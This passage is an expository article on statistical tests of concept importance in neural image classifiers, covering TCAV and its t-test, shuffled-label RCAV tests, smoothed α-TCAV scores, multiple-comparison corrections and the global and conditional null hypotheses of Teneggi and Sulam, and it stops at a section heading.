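# Statistical tests of concept importance in neural classifiers and the error rates they control

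## Concept scores and the errors a test can control

A neural network that classifies images turns thousands of pixel values into a label through internal numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Concept-based explanation methods describe what the network does in terms of concepts, which are human-understandable properties, such as "stripes", that may play a role in its output. Most of these methods give each concept a score. A hypothesis test turns the score into a decision about the concept, with a known limit on how often that decision will be wrong in one particular way.

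Users of concept scores need to decide which concepts matter to a model. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, give the example of a radiologist who wants to know whether a model used a lung nodule's size and spiky outline to rate the nodule's malignancy. If size scores 0.8 and outline 0.6, the radiologist can't tell from the scores alone whether the difference is meaningful or whether 0.6 is high. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found no consensus on which metrics to use. They noted that many studies rely on a handful of examples that look right.

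### Encoders, heads and concept vectors

The analysis splits the classifier into two parts. An encoder $f$ maps an input $x$ to an embedding $h = f(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers. A prediction head $g$ maps the embedding to one output per class, so the prediction is $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$. The split can come after any layer, and the embedding is that layer's activations. Both parts stay fixed throughout the analysis.

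A concept is represented as a direction in the embedding space, and there are two common ways to find one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, learn it from example images. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures, then runs both through the encoder. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of embeddings. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The example set can be small. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

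The other way to get a concept vector needs no example images. A vision-language model such as CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and a matching caption have nearby embeddings in a shared space. The text encoder's embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector for stripes. This takes much less effort, but it works only when the classifier's head acts on that same shared space, and the vector represents whatever the text encoder learned to associate with the word.

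With a concept vector $c_j$ in hand, the analyst can compute two quantities that are easy to mix up. The concept value is the projection of an image's embedding onto the vector,

$$z_j = \langle c_j, h \rangle,$$

and it measures how much of concept $j$ the image contains. With suitable scaling it lies between −1 and 1. The sensitivity uses the gradient of the head in place of the embedding,

$$S_j(x) = \langle c_j, \nabla g_k(h) \rangle,$$

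and it measures how fast the output for class $k$ would rise if the embedding moved slightly along the vector. A zebra photograph can have a high concept value for stripes and a sensitivity of zero. Kim and colleagues summarise the sensitivities over a class in the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"), the share of the class's inputs for which $S_j(x)$ is positive.

### What a score leaves open

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that 0.5 is the TCAV score to expect from a direction with no meaning. A score of 0.5 therefore should not be read as moderate importance. Kim and colleagues had already warned that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV, because the linear classifier will still find some boundary, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to it.

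An average score of 0.5 can also hide extreme scores for single vectors. If only a linear head follows the layer, the gradient $\nabla g_k$ is the same for every image, so the sensitivity has the same sign for every image and each vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) avoid such layers for this reason in *Explaining Explainability*. About ten of twenty random directions in such a layer would get a perfect score.

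Scores also vary between runs, because each CAV depends on which random pictures the analyst drew. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the same concept scoring 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. Their analysis shows that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, and *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of why. Suppose the estimated sensitivity for one image follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it is positive is then $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For a neutral concept, $\mu$ is zero, so this probability is one half for every $N$. More random pictures bring the estimate closer to zero but don't make its sign more predictable. The score is therefore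 least reproducible for borderline concepts.

Ranking the concepts does not avoid these problems, because some concept always ranks first. If twenty concepts play no role and their scores are independent normal noise, the highest score is still, on average, almost 1.9 standard deviations above their common mean. For example, Kim and colleagues found that "dotted" scored high for the class "zebra" in one layer of an image network, and they eliminated the vectors behind that score only when they applied a significance test over repeated runs.

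### Null hypotheses, p-values and errors

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the precise statement of "this concept does not matter" that the test tries to reject. The data then yield a p-value $p$ between 0 and 1. A p-value is valid if small values are suitably rare when the null hypothesis is true:

$$P(p \le u) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The analyst fixes a level $\alpha$ in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when $p \le \alpha$. Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a Type I error, which here means calling an unimportant concept important. Validity caps its probability at $\alpha$. (Some of the tests in this field use e-values instead, nonnegative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.)

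A procedure that never rejects anything makes no Type I errors but is useless, so a test also needs power, the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. Power depends on the sample size, the strength of the effect and the choice of test, and no general guarantee covers it. A rejection has a bounded error rate, but a failure to reject may mean either that the concept is irrelevant or that the test was weak. A very small p-value does not imply a large effect, because with enough images even a concept with a tiny effect can produce one.

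### Testing many concepts

Analysts seldom test a single concept. Suppose a classifier makes no use of any of 20 concepts, and an analyst tests each of them independently at level 0.05, with tests that err exactly 5% of the time. The expected number of false findings is $20 \times 0.05 = 1$. The probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Even though each test controls its own error rate, the analysis as a whole will more likely than not report at least one false finding. The number of tests also grows quickly, because each concept is tested for each class at each layer. Twenty concepts, ten classes and five layers make a thousand hypotheses. If every null hypothesis is true, testing each at the 0.05 level will produce fifty false findings on average.

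*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this happening in a language model. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a text encoder, with its weights set at random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the authors correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes these findings.

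Researchers can choose which error rate a correction controls. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. The Bonferroni rule keeps it at most $\alpha$ by testing each of $m$ hypotheses at level $\alpha/m$. This works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one error happens is at most the sum of the separate chances, and $m$ chances of $\alpha/m$ add up to $\alpha$. In the example with 20 concepts, the threshold falls to 0.0025, and the chance of a false finding falls from 0.64 to just under 0.05.

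The price is power. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that many investigations do not need so strict a guarantee and proposed another target. Let $R$ be the number of rejections and $V$ the number of those that are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rejections,

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right],$$

which counts as zero when nothing is rejected. Their rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $iq/m$, and rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. They proved that this keeps the FDR at or below $q$ when the test statistics are independent, a condition that concepts measured on the same images will often fail to meet.

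Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial of two heart-attack treatments. The trial made 15 comparisons of patient outcomes, and the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for the reduction in deaths. Bonferroni at 0.05 uses a threshold of $0.05/15 \approx 0.0033$ and rejects three hypotheses, not including the one for mortality. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule compares the fourth p-value with $4 \times 0.05/15 \approx 0.013$ and rejects four, including the one for mortality.

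When every null hypothesis is true, the two error rates are equal, because any rejection makes the share of false rejections 1. Otherwise the FDR is never larger than the FWER and can be much smaller. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so a particular list of concepts may contain a much higher share of errors than $q$. This risk seems reasonable when screening many candidates before closer study. If a single finding would be enough to withdraw a medical classifier, the FWER is safer to control.

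### Three different questions

A test controls the error rate only for the null hypothesis it tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made from it among the field's recurring failures. The risk is considerable with concepts because "importance" is used for three different questions: whether the output is sensitive to a direction in the embedding, whether the model's prediction depends statistically on the concept, and whether the true label depends statistically on it.

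Whether the network encodes the concept at all is a separate question from these, and Schnoor and colleagues answer it by measuring how accurately a linear classifier separates concept images from other images. Nicolson and colleagues found that "striped" images could be separated from others with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested of an ImageNet classifier. Yet the TCAV scores suggested that the concept influenced the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer and that the classes were not sensitive to it in earlier layers.

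Sensitivity describes how the head's output would change if an embedding moved along the concept vector, even if no real image has the resulting embedding. The prediction $\hat{Y}$ depends statistically on the concept value $Z_j$ if, over a population of real images, knowing $Z_j$ gives information about $\hat{Y}$. Teneggi and Sulam write the simplest null hypothesis of this kind, that the two are independent, as $\hat{Y} \perp Z_j$. They also prove that, even for a linear head, predictions can depend on the concept when the head's weights are orthogonal to the concept vector.

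A toy classifier shows the gap in both directions. Suppose its embedding has two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the concept vector points along the first, so the concept value is $h_1$.

- Let the head compute $\hat{y} = h_2$, and let $h_2$ tend to be high in images where $h_1$ is high. The sensitivity is zero everywhere, yet prediction and concept are dependent.
- Let the head compute $\hat{y} = h_1 + h_2$, and let $h_2 = e - h_1$ in every image, where $e$ varies independently of $h_1$. The sensitivity is positive everywhere and the TCAV score is 1. The prediction equals $e$, which is independent of the concept.

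Another problem with sensitivity is that the direction may not represent the concept alone. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions, so the class "striped triangles" received a high TCAV score for "red", although red was not part of the class's definition. The researchers think it unlikely that the network used the colour, because it misclassified none of the 2,374 striped triangles in the test set.

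Replacing the prediction $\hat{Y}$ with the true label $Y$ turns a question about the classifier into one about the world. If a cow detector's output depends on the grass in a picture, and cows in the test photographs are no more likely than other animals to stand on grass, then the prediction depends on grass but the label does not. The reverse happens when a classifier has failed to learn a concept that does distinguish the classes. Teneggi and Sulam use this distinction to separate their own tests from post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which fit a sparse linear model from concept values to labels. If such a model is treated as a test, its null hypothesis is about $Y$.

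Labels are sometimes the right outcome to study. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) studies a network that predicts from DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. It tests whether groups of network units carry information about the measured accessibility that the rest of the layer does not. When the tests use the units' activations, a rejection identifies a group that carries such information, regardless of how the later layers use it.

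The random BERT shows how different the questions can be. A simple classifier trained on its activations predicted the sentiment of the reviews with better than trivial accuracy, presumably because the activations retain traces of the words even when the weights are random. A test of the true label against those activations could therefore correctly reject its null hypothesis in a network that has never learned anything about sentiment.

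## Comparing a concept's score with scores from random vectors

A TCAV score depends on which random images are used to train the concept vector, and even a vector trained on meaningless images gets a score. Kim and colleagues dealt with both problems by repeating the calculation many times and testing the resulting scores.

### The TCAV test step by step

1. Collect images of the concept and keep them for the whole test.
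2. Draw a set of random images, train a linear classifier to separate the concept images from them, and take its concept vector $c^{(r)}$, scaled to length 1.
3. For every image $x$ of class $k$, with embedding $h$, compute the sensitivity $S_r(x) = \langle c^{(r)}, \nabla g_k(h) \rangle$, which is the derivative of the class output along the vector.
4. Compute the TCAV score $T_r$, the share of these images for which $S_r(x)$ is positive.
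5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random images until there are $s$ scores.
6. With $\bar{T}$ the mean of the scores and $\hat{\sigma}$ their standard deviation, compute
$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{s}}$$
and reject the null hypothesis of an expected score of 0.5 if $t$ is too far from zero in either direction.

Kim and colleagues typically made 500 runs because they reasoned that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across runs. In software, the user chooses the number of runs, and the usage example for the TCAV package on PyPI, the Python package index, sets it to 2. With two runs, $t$ must exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the test has almost no power.

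Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, rejecting only when $p < \alpha/m$ with $m = 2$. They wrote that this would further control the false discovery rate, but the Bonferroni rule is designed to control the family-wise error rate. They also did not say which two hypotheses they were counting. Their charts for GoogLeNet, an image network, show at least three concepts at about ten layers for each class. That makes roughly thirty hypotheses per class, so a full correction would divide $\alpha$ by at least thirty. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, sets $m$ to the number of concepts tested, which still leaves out the layers and classes.

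### Random concepts as the baseline

Some analysts compare the concept's scores with the scores of random concepts instead of with 0.5. To make a random concept, they put a second set of random images in place of the concept images and train the vector as before. Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 vectors per concept, each with the same concept images and a different random set. They got their random vectors by pairing random sets with one another. They then used Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different variances:

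$$t = \frac{\bar{T}_C - \bar{T}_0}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}_C^2/s_C + \hat{\sigma}_0^2/s_0}}.$$

The subscript $C$ marks the concept's scores and $0$ marks those from random vectors. The mean random score was often very close to 0.5, so the choice of baseline usually makes little difference. The variance assumption matters less here than in the ordinary t-test. For that test, *Detecting Concepts* tells readers to check that the scores are normal with equal variances and to use a non-parametric test otherwise. Independence is still a problem, because random vectors that share an image set have related scores.

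Nicolson and colleagues called a concept meaningful if $p$ was below 0.01, a threshold they chose to reduce false discoveries. One of their analyses covered 16 concepts and 6 ImageNet classes, which gives 96 hypotheses per layer. If every null hypothesis were true, even a valid test at this threshold would produce about one false finding per layer.

A rejection also applies only to the layer tested, and significant results from different layers can contradict each other. In 14% of the concept and class pairs in that analysis, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest about whether the concept raised or lowered the class output. In 2.1% of the pairs, the layers split evenly.

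### What varies between runs

The runs use the same network, class images and concept images, and differ only in their random images. The null hypothesis is therefore about an average over draws of random images, for one set of concept images. There is little reason to expect this average to be exactly 0.5, whatever the concept.

In most experiments a larger sample costs something. A medical trial needs more patients, for example. In the TCAV test the analyst gets a larger sample by letting the program run for longer, and enough runs will make any fixed offset significant. Suppose the scores have mean 0.52 and standard deviation 0.10. With 30 runs,

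$$t = \frac{0.02}{0.10/\sqrt{30}} \approx 1.1,$$

and the p-value is about 0.28. With 500 runs, $t$ is about 4.5 and the p-value about 0.00001. The concept, the network and the average score are the same in both cases. About 100 runs would be enough to cross the 0.05 threshold.

A meaningless concept can also produce a large offset, not only one like 0.02 that an analyst could dismiss as too small to matter. Suppose the "concept images" are a random set of the same size as the other random sets, and the concept vector is their mean embedding minus the mean embedding of the random images. This difference of means is a common alternative to training a classifier. For one class image, the sensitivity in run $r$ is then $A - B_r$, where $A$ and $B_r$ are the projections of the concept set's mean and the random set's mean onto the gradient.

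All these projections come from the same distribution, but $A$ stays fixed while $B_r$ changes. The number of runs with positive sensitivity is the rank of $A$ among the $B_r$, and every rank from 0 to $s$ is equally likely. The average score of this meaningless concept is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. A t-test against 0.5 at the 0.05 level rejects 65% of the time with 30 runs and 91% of the time with 500.

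This extreme case occurs with a single class image, or in a layer followed only by a linear head, where all images have the same gradient. In earlier layers, the score averages over images with different gradients, which should bring a meaningless concept's score closer to 0.5. Some offset will remain, and the t-test cannot distinguish an offset due to the concept from one due to the particular images in the set.

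Nicolson and colleagues found a related problem in a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They trained vectors to separate images of clinical concepts, such as irregular vascular structures, from random images, but the vectors did so with only 50–65% accuracy, little better than guessing. Yet many of these concepts had scores that agreed across layers over repeated significance tests. The researchers concluded that the vectors could not produce meaningful scores.

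The calculation also suggests that, because the concept set is one collection of images, the analyst should rank its score among those of many other collections treated in exactly the same way. More runs per collection would then make every score more precise without making a meaningless concept look exceptional.

### A null distribution from shuffled labels

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar test as part of a method called RCAV ("robust concept activation vectors"). RCAV changed both the score and the test.

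The score uses a real step along the concept vector in place of a derivative. With $g_k$ now the predicted probability of class $k$ and $\eta$ the step size, which they set to 10, the sensitivity of one image is

$$s(x) = g_k\!\left(h + \eta \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert}\right) - g_k(h).$$

This accounts for curvature in the layers after the embedding, which a derivative misses. The class score $S$ is the share of the class's images with $s(x) \geq 0$, minus 0.5, so a score of zero means no consistent effect.

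To train a concept vector, Pfau and colleagues separate the images of one concept from those of related concepts, such as stripes from dots and zigzags. For the null distribution they shuffle the labels, so that each image keeps its embedding but may now count as "striped" when it is dotted. They train a new vector on the shuffled labels, compute its score $S_b$, and repeat this $B$ times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors that do at least as well as the real one:

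$$p = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\left(|S_b| \ge |S|\right).$$

More shuffles make the p-value more precise but do not push it towards zero, so the analyst can't obtain significance just by running more of them. If the labels carry no information about the embeddings, the real vector is equivalent to another shuffled vector, and its rank is random. The formula is then very slightly too lenient because it can return exactly zero. Adding 1 to both the count and $B$ fixes this.

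Pfau and colleagues used 500 shuffles and a Bonferroni correction. They also stopped each calculation as soon as a non-significant result was certain, which made the test about four times faster than TCAV's on average.

They give two reasons for dropping the t-test: the scores of shuffled vectors are not normally distributed, and the t-test underestimates how much those scores vary. The second reason fits the simple case above, where variation between runs does not include variation between concept sets.

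Measuring a false positive rate requires concepts that are known not to matter. Kim and colleagues instead checked their score using networks trained on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a caption written into each image. They varied how often the caption was wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely tracked this reliance. The experiment tests whether the score reflects the relative importance of picture and caption, but it does not measure how often the test accepts irrelevant concepts.

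Pfau and colleagues tested GoogLeNet with concepts that seemed unrelated to the class (colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark") and counted every significant result as a false positive. With the t-test on TCAV scores, all the results were significant, even after correction for multiple testing. With RCAV, 5% of the colour results and 13% of the texture results were significant before correction, and none were significant after it.

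They then applied each test to each score on the shark textures, without correction. One of the tests draws random directions in the embedding space instead of shuffling labels.

| Score | Shuffled labels | Random directions | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAV | 13% | 40% | 93% |
| TCAV | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The choice of test matters, since the t-test does badly with either score. But shuffling alone is not enough, because with the original TCAV score the shuffling test reported 60% of the textures as significant, when it should err at most 5% of the time.

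The 60% has at least two possible explanations. GoogLeNet may be sensitive to texture when it classifies sharks. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth and chose the pairs because they looked unrelated. The other explanation is that shuffling tests a different null hypothesis, that the labels are arbitrary. A network can encode stripes but hardly use them in its output for "shark". The labels then carry information about the embeddings, so the null hypothesis is false and the bound on Type I errors does not apply.

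The sample is also small. Three textures at five layers would make 15 tests, which fits the reported percentages (13% is two out of 15). Finding no false positives in 15 tests is weak evidence of a low error rate, because 15 independent tests would produce none about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 18%.

Shuffling has its own weakness near the output. Pfau and colleagues note that the rest of the network is closer to linear there, and that with a linear head every vector has $|S| = 0.5$. Every shuffled vector then ties with the real one, so $p = 1$ and the test can never reject the null hypothesis.

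They tested the new score, RCAV, on images of lymph node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples. They changed the contrast again to measure how sensitive the model was to it in each image. At an early layer, RCAV ordered pairs of images correctly by sensitivity 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV. The gap was smaller at three later layers, where RCAV was correct 83–91% of the time and TCAV 68–70%.

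### Stable vectors and unstable scores

The run-to-run variation that the t-test uses has been the subject of more recent theory. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse the same set-up as the TCAV test, in which the concept images are fixed and the analyst draws $N$ random ones. They prove that as $N$ grows, the vector $c_N$ from a logistic regression settles on a limit $c_\infty$, with

$$\sqrt{N}\,(c_N - c_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

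where $\Sigma$ is a fixed covariance matrix. This is the source of the $1/N$ rate for the vector's variance. The sensitivity of any one image is a projection of the vector, so its variance falls at the same rate.

The TCAV score may not converge even when the concept vector does, because the score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity to that vector. The sign can stay unpredictable for images whose sensitivity to the limiting vector is zero or nearly zero. Averaging over more class images does not remove the effect, because all the images share the same vector and many of their signs can flip together.

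Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the variance of the scores, where $N$ is the number of random images and ranged from 10 to 300. In one layer of the image network ResNet-50 they obtained $0.0396/N + 0.00134$. This gives a standard deviation of 0.052 with 30 random images and 0.038 with 300, and adding more images cannot bring it below about 0.037. The lower limit was about 0.15 in one layer of a text classifier that judges the sentiment of film reviews.

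These floors are extrapolated from fitted curves and depend on the method. In the same ResNet-50 layer, vectors computed as a difference of means had a floor of only 0.018. If no image had a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero, the variance would eventually fall to zero, though perhaps only with far more random images than anyone uses.

The mean of $s$ independent scores, one from each run, has $1/s$ times the variance of a single score. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with random sets of modest size to get a stable score. If the goal is a stable vector, for instance to steer a model's behaviour, it is better to put all the random images into one run and use the difference of means.

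This is good advice for estimating an average score, but it doesn't fix the t-test, because more runs shrink the standard error without changing the offset. The offset depends on the size of the random sets. In the normal model of Schnoor and colleagues, a vector trained on $n$ images gives one class image an expected score of $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\mu/\sigma)$. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.05, the expected score is 0.64 with 50 images and 0.87 with 500. Two analysts who use random sets of different sizes may therefore report quite different average scores for the same concept in the same network, each with a small standard error.

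### Smoothing the count

Schnoor and colleagues argue against splitting the images over many runs. They propose to use all of them for one vector and to replace the count of signs with a smooth function. Their method, α-TCAV, takes its name from a sharpness parameter, written $a$ here because $\alpha$ already stands for the test level. An image with sensitivity $S$ contributes

$$\Phi(aS)$$

in place of 1 or 0. An image with a sensitivity near zero then contributes about one half, so a small change in the vector has only a small effect. When $a$ is very large the function becomes the original count, and when $a$ is close to zero every image contributes one half whatever its sensitivity.

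They single out two values of $a$. For both values, $N$ is the total number of images, and $\sigma^2/N$ is the variance of the sensitivity when all $N$ images are used to compute one vector.

The matched value, $a^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{N/(s-1)}$, reproduces the expected score of the multi-run method with $s$ runs. Under the normal model, the smoothed score equals the average of all the multi-run scores compatible with the one pooled vector. This averaging removes the noise from dividing the images into batches, so the smoothed score's variance can't be higher than the multi-run score's. For a neutral concept, the ratio of the smoothed score's variance to the multi-run score's is $2s \arcsin(1/s)/\pi$, which is 0.67 for two runs and approaches 0.64 for many.

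The calibrated value, $a^\dagger = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$, turns the score into a probability. Under a flat prior, which treats every value of the true sensitivity $\mu$ as equally plausible, $\Phi(\sqrt{N}S/\sigma)$ is the posterior probability that $\mu$ is positive.

The table compares the methods for a single class image under the normal model. The multi-run method uses five runs. For the neutral concept $\mu$ is zero, and for the positive concept $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma$ is 2.

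| Method | Neutral: mean | Neutral: variance | Positive: mean | Positive: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, signs | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Five vectors, signs averaged | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| One vector, smoothed with $a^*$ | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| One vector, smoothed with $a^\dagger$ | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Splitting the images greatly reduces the variance for a neutral concept, as Wenkmann and Garreau say. But for a clearly positive concept, splitting them moves the score towards 0.5 and slightly raises the variance, because each of the five vectors is noisier.

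The uncertainty differs from image to image, so a class score can't use a single value of $\sigma$. Schnoor and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix of the concept vector once and project it onto each image's gradient, which gives a standard deviation $\tau_i$ for the sensitivity $S_i$ of image $i$. The class score is then the average of $\Phi(\kappa S_i/\tau_i)$ over the images, with $\kappa = 1$ for the calibrated version and $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ for the matched one.

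The experiment used bird photographs and a fixed ResNet-18 encoder with a nonlinear head. It covered ten attributes, ten bird classes and three separately trained networks. For each setting, the researchers redrew the images for the concept vector 250 times, using a total of 40, 160 or 400 images. They used five batches for the multi-run method.

The matched score had the lowest variance of the four methods and stayed close to the multi-run average. The plain count on a single vector varied most. The order of the concepts hardly changed. The matched score's rank correlation with the multi-run score was near 1, as was the calibrated score's with the plain count. The main gain is therefore in precision, which makes little difference when an analyst only wants to rank well-separated concepts.

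### Calibrated probabilities and Type I error

For one image in the normal model, a calibrated score of 0.95 can serve as a one-sided test result at the 0.05 level. If $\mu = 0$, then $\sqrt{N}S/\sigma$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the score is uniform between 0 and 1. One minus the score is then a valid one-sided p-value, and rejecting neutrality when the score is above 0.975 or below 0.025 gives a Type I error of 5%.

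Such a test would also repair the main fault of the t-test. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept images as a random sample too. For a difference of means, with $n_C$ concept images and $n_0$ random ones, the covariance of the vector is

$$\frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_0}{n_0},$$

where $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariances of the two groups of embeddings. Drawing more random images shrinks only the second term. The t-test ignores the first, which can be large, since Wenkmann and Garreau report an average of about 50 images per concept in Broden, a widely used collection.

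This guarantee does not extend to the class score, which averages over many images that share one concept vector. The average of dependent uniform variables is generally not uniform. The score's distribution for a neutral concept depends on how much the gradients differ, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.95 has no known error rate. The theory also assumes that the covariance is known, but in practice it is estimated.

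"Calibrated" also means something different from error control. Among many cases with a score of 0.8, the true sensitivity should be positive in 80%, if the flat prior describes those cases. A flat prior gives no weight to a sensitivity of exactly zero, so the score compares only positive with negative sensitivity and leaves out the possibility that the concept is irrelevant. If an analyst screened a thousand neutral concepts on one image each, about fifty would score above 0.95.

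Calibration also depends on the reference used to check the scores. In the bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues checked them against the signs given by a reference vector trained on a larger set of images. The calibrated score did best when this vector was based on a comparison of all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it. That comparison partly reflects differences between species, because some species have the attribute more often than others. When the researchers instead compared birds within each species and averaged the results, the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies less well, and the matched score was generally more reliable.

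## Three definitions of an unimportant concept

Teneggi and Sulam start by defining an unimportant concept in three ways, whereas the TCAV t-test and the shuffling test of Pfau and colleagues start with a score. Each definition is a statement about the distribution of the classifier's output, and Teneggi and Sulam test it with a sequential betting procedure.

Their example is a classifier's score for the class "dog", with "stick", "tail" and "paws" as the concepts. We can illustrate it with invented numbers, treating each concept as either present or absent in a photograph. Half of the photographs show both a tail and paws, 20% show a tail without paws, and 30% show no tail. The score is 0.9 for photographs with both a tail and paws and 0.1 for all others, so sticks have no effect on it. But dogs like to carry sticks, so a stick appears in 30% of the photographs with both a tail and paws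 and in only 5% of the others.

### Global importance

The global null hypothesis for concept $j$ is the plain independence of prediction and concept value:

$$H^{G}_{0,j}: \hat{Y} \perp Z_j.$$

The global null hypothesis is false for "stick". Photographs with a stick average a score of 0.79, and those without one average 0.44. Given enough photographs, a good test will classify "stick" as globally important. This isn't a Type I error, because the output depends statistically on the presence of a stick.

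With a linear head, $\hat{Y} = \langle w, H \rangle$, checking whether the weights are orthogonal to the concept vector can't replace the test, because dependence also involves the way embeddings vary across images. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{Y}, Z) = w^\top \Sigma\, c.$$

Take two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and let $w = (1, 0)$, so the output is the first feature.

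- With $c = (0, 1)$, the inner product is 0. The concept value is the second feature, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the output, so the two are dependent.
- With $c = (-0.6, 1)$, the inner product is −0.6. The covariance is $-0.6 + 0.6 = 0$, and for jointly normal variables this implies independence.

Teneggi and Sulam's proof covers both cases for embeddings with length 1 and at least three dimensions. To get dependence with orthogonal vectors, they draw embeddings uniformly from a sphere and use two coordinates as the output and the concept value. The squares of the coordinates must add up to 1, so if one coordinate is close to 1, the others must be close to 0. The two coordinates have zero correlation, so a test for linear correlation would miss the dependence.

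To get independence without orthogonality, they set the concept value to $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ with equal probability, then choose the rest of the embedding so that the output has the same distribution in both cases. This construction needs the third dimension because the embeddings must have length 1, a restriction that the example with two normal features does not have.

The same distinction applies to pairs of concepts. Two concepts may have orthogonal vectors even though their values rise and fall together in real images, as the two features above do. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) interprets a cosine similarity near 0 between two concept vectors as a sign of "orthogonality and independence", but it shows only the first.

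### Global conditional importance

The global null hypothesis takes no account of the other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam therefore define a conditional version, in which $Z_{-j}$ stands for the values of all the concepts on the analyst's list except $j$:

$$H^{GC}_{0,j}: \hat{Y} \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}.$$

If this is true, the concept gives no information about the output beyond what the rest of the list gives. It is true for "stick", because tail and paws determine the score. "Stick" is therefore important by the global definition but unimportant by the conditional one.

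The definition follows *Panning for Gold* (2016), in which Candès, Fan and colleagues wanted to find the few variables, among many, on which an outcome depends. They objected to unconditional tests because these also pick out variables, such as "stick", that don't influence the outcome but correlate with ones that do.

For some purposes, though, the global definition is better. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, note that independence between a prediction and a protected attribute is a standard fairness criterion called demographic parity. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output of a skin-lesion classifier varies with skin tone. If skin tone affects the output only through the contrast between lesion and skin, and "contrast" is also on the list of concepts, the conditional null hypothesis for skin tone is true. The auditor would therefore find nothing, even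 if the classifier gave systematically different outputs for patients with different skin tones.

A concept can also be conditionally important but globally unimportant, so conditional importance is not simply a stricter form of global importance. Candès and colleagues give an example with two independent variables, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability one half, and an outcome of 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither variable alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. They also state that the two kinds of hypothesis coincide for independent variables, which this example contradicts. Raskutti and colleagues prove that one direction does hold, because the conditional null hypothesis implies the global one if a variable is independent of the others.

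Linear classifiers can show the same pattern through suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being predictive themselves. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), one feature is the sum of a useful signal and a distractor, and the other is the distractor alone. A model with weights 1 and −1 subtracts the distractor and recovers the signal exactly. Its output is independent of the distractor, although the model uses the distractor in every prediction.

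*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests that lighting could be a suppressor in image classification. If the head corrects its evidence for paws according to the photograph's brightness, a global test may find nothing for "brightness", but a conditional test with "paws" on the list could detect it.

### How the list changes the answer

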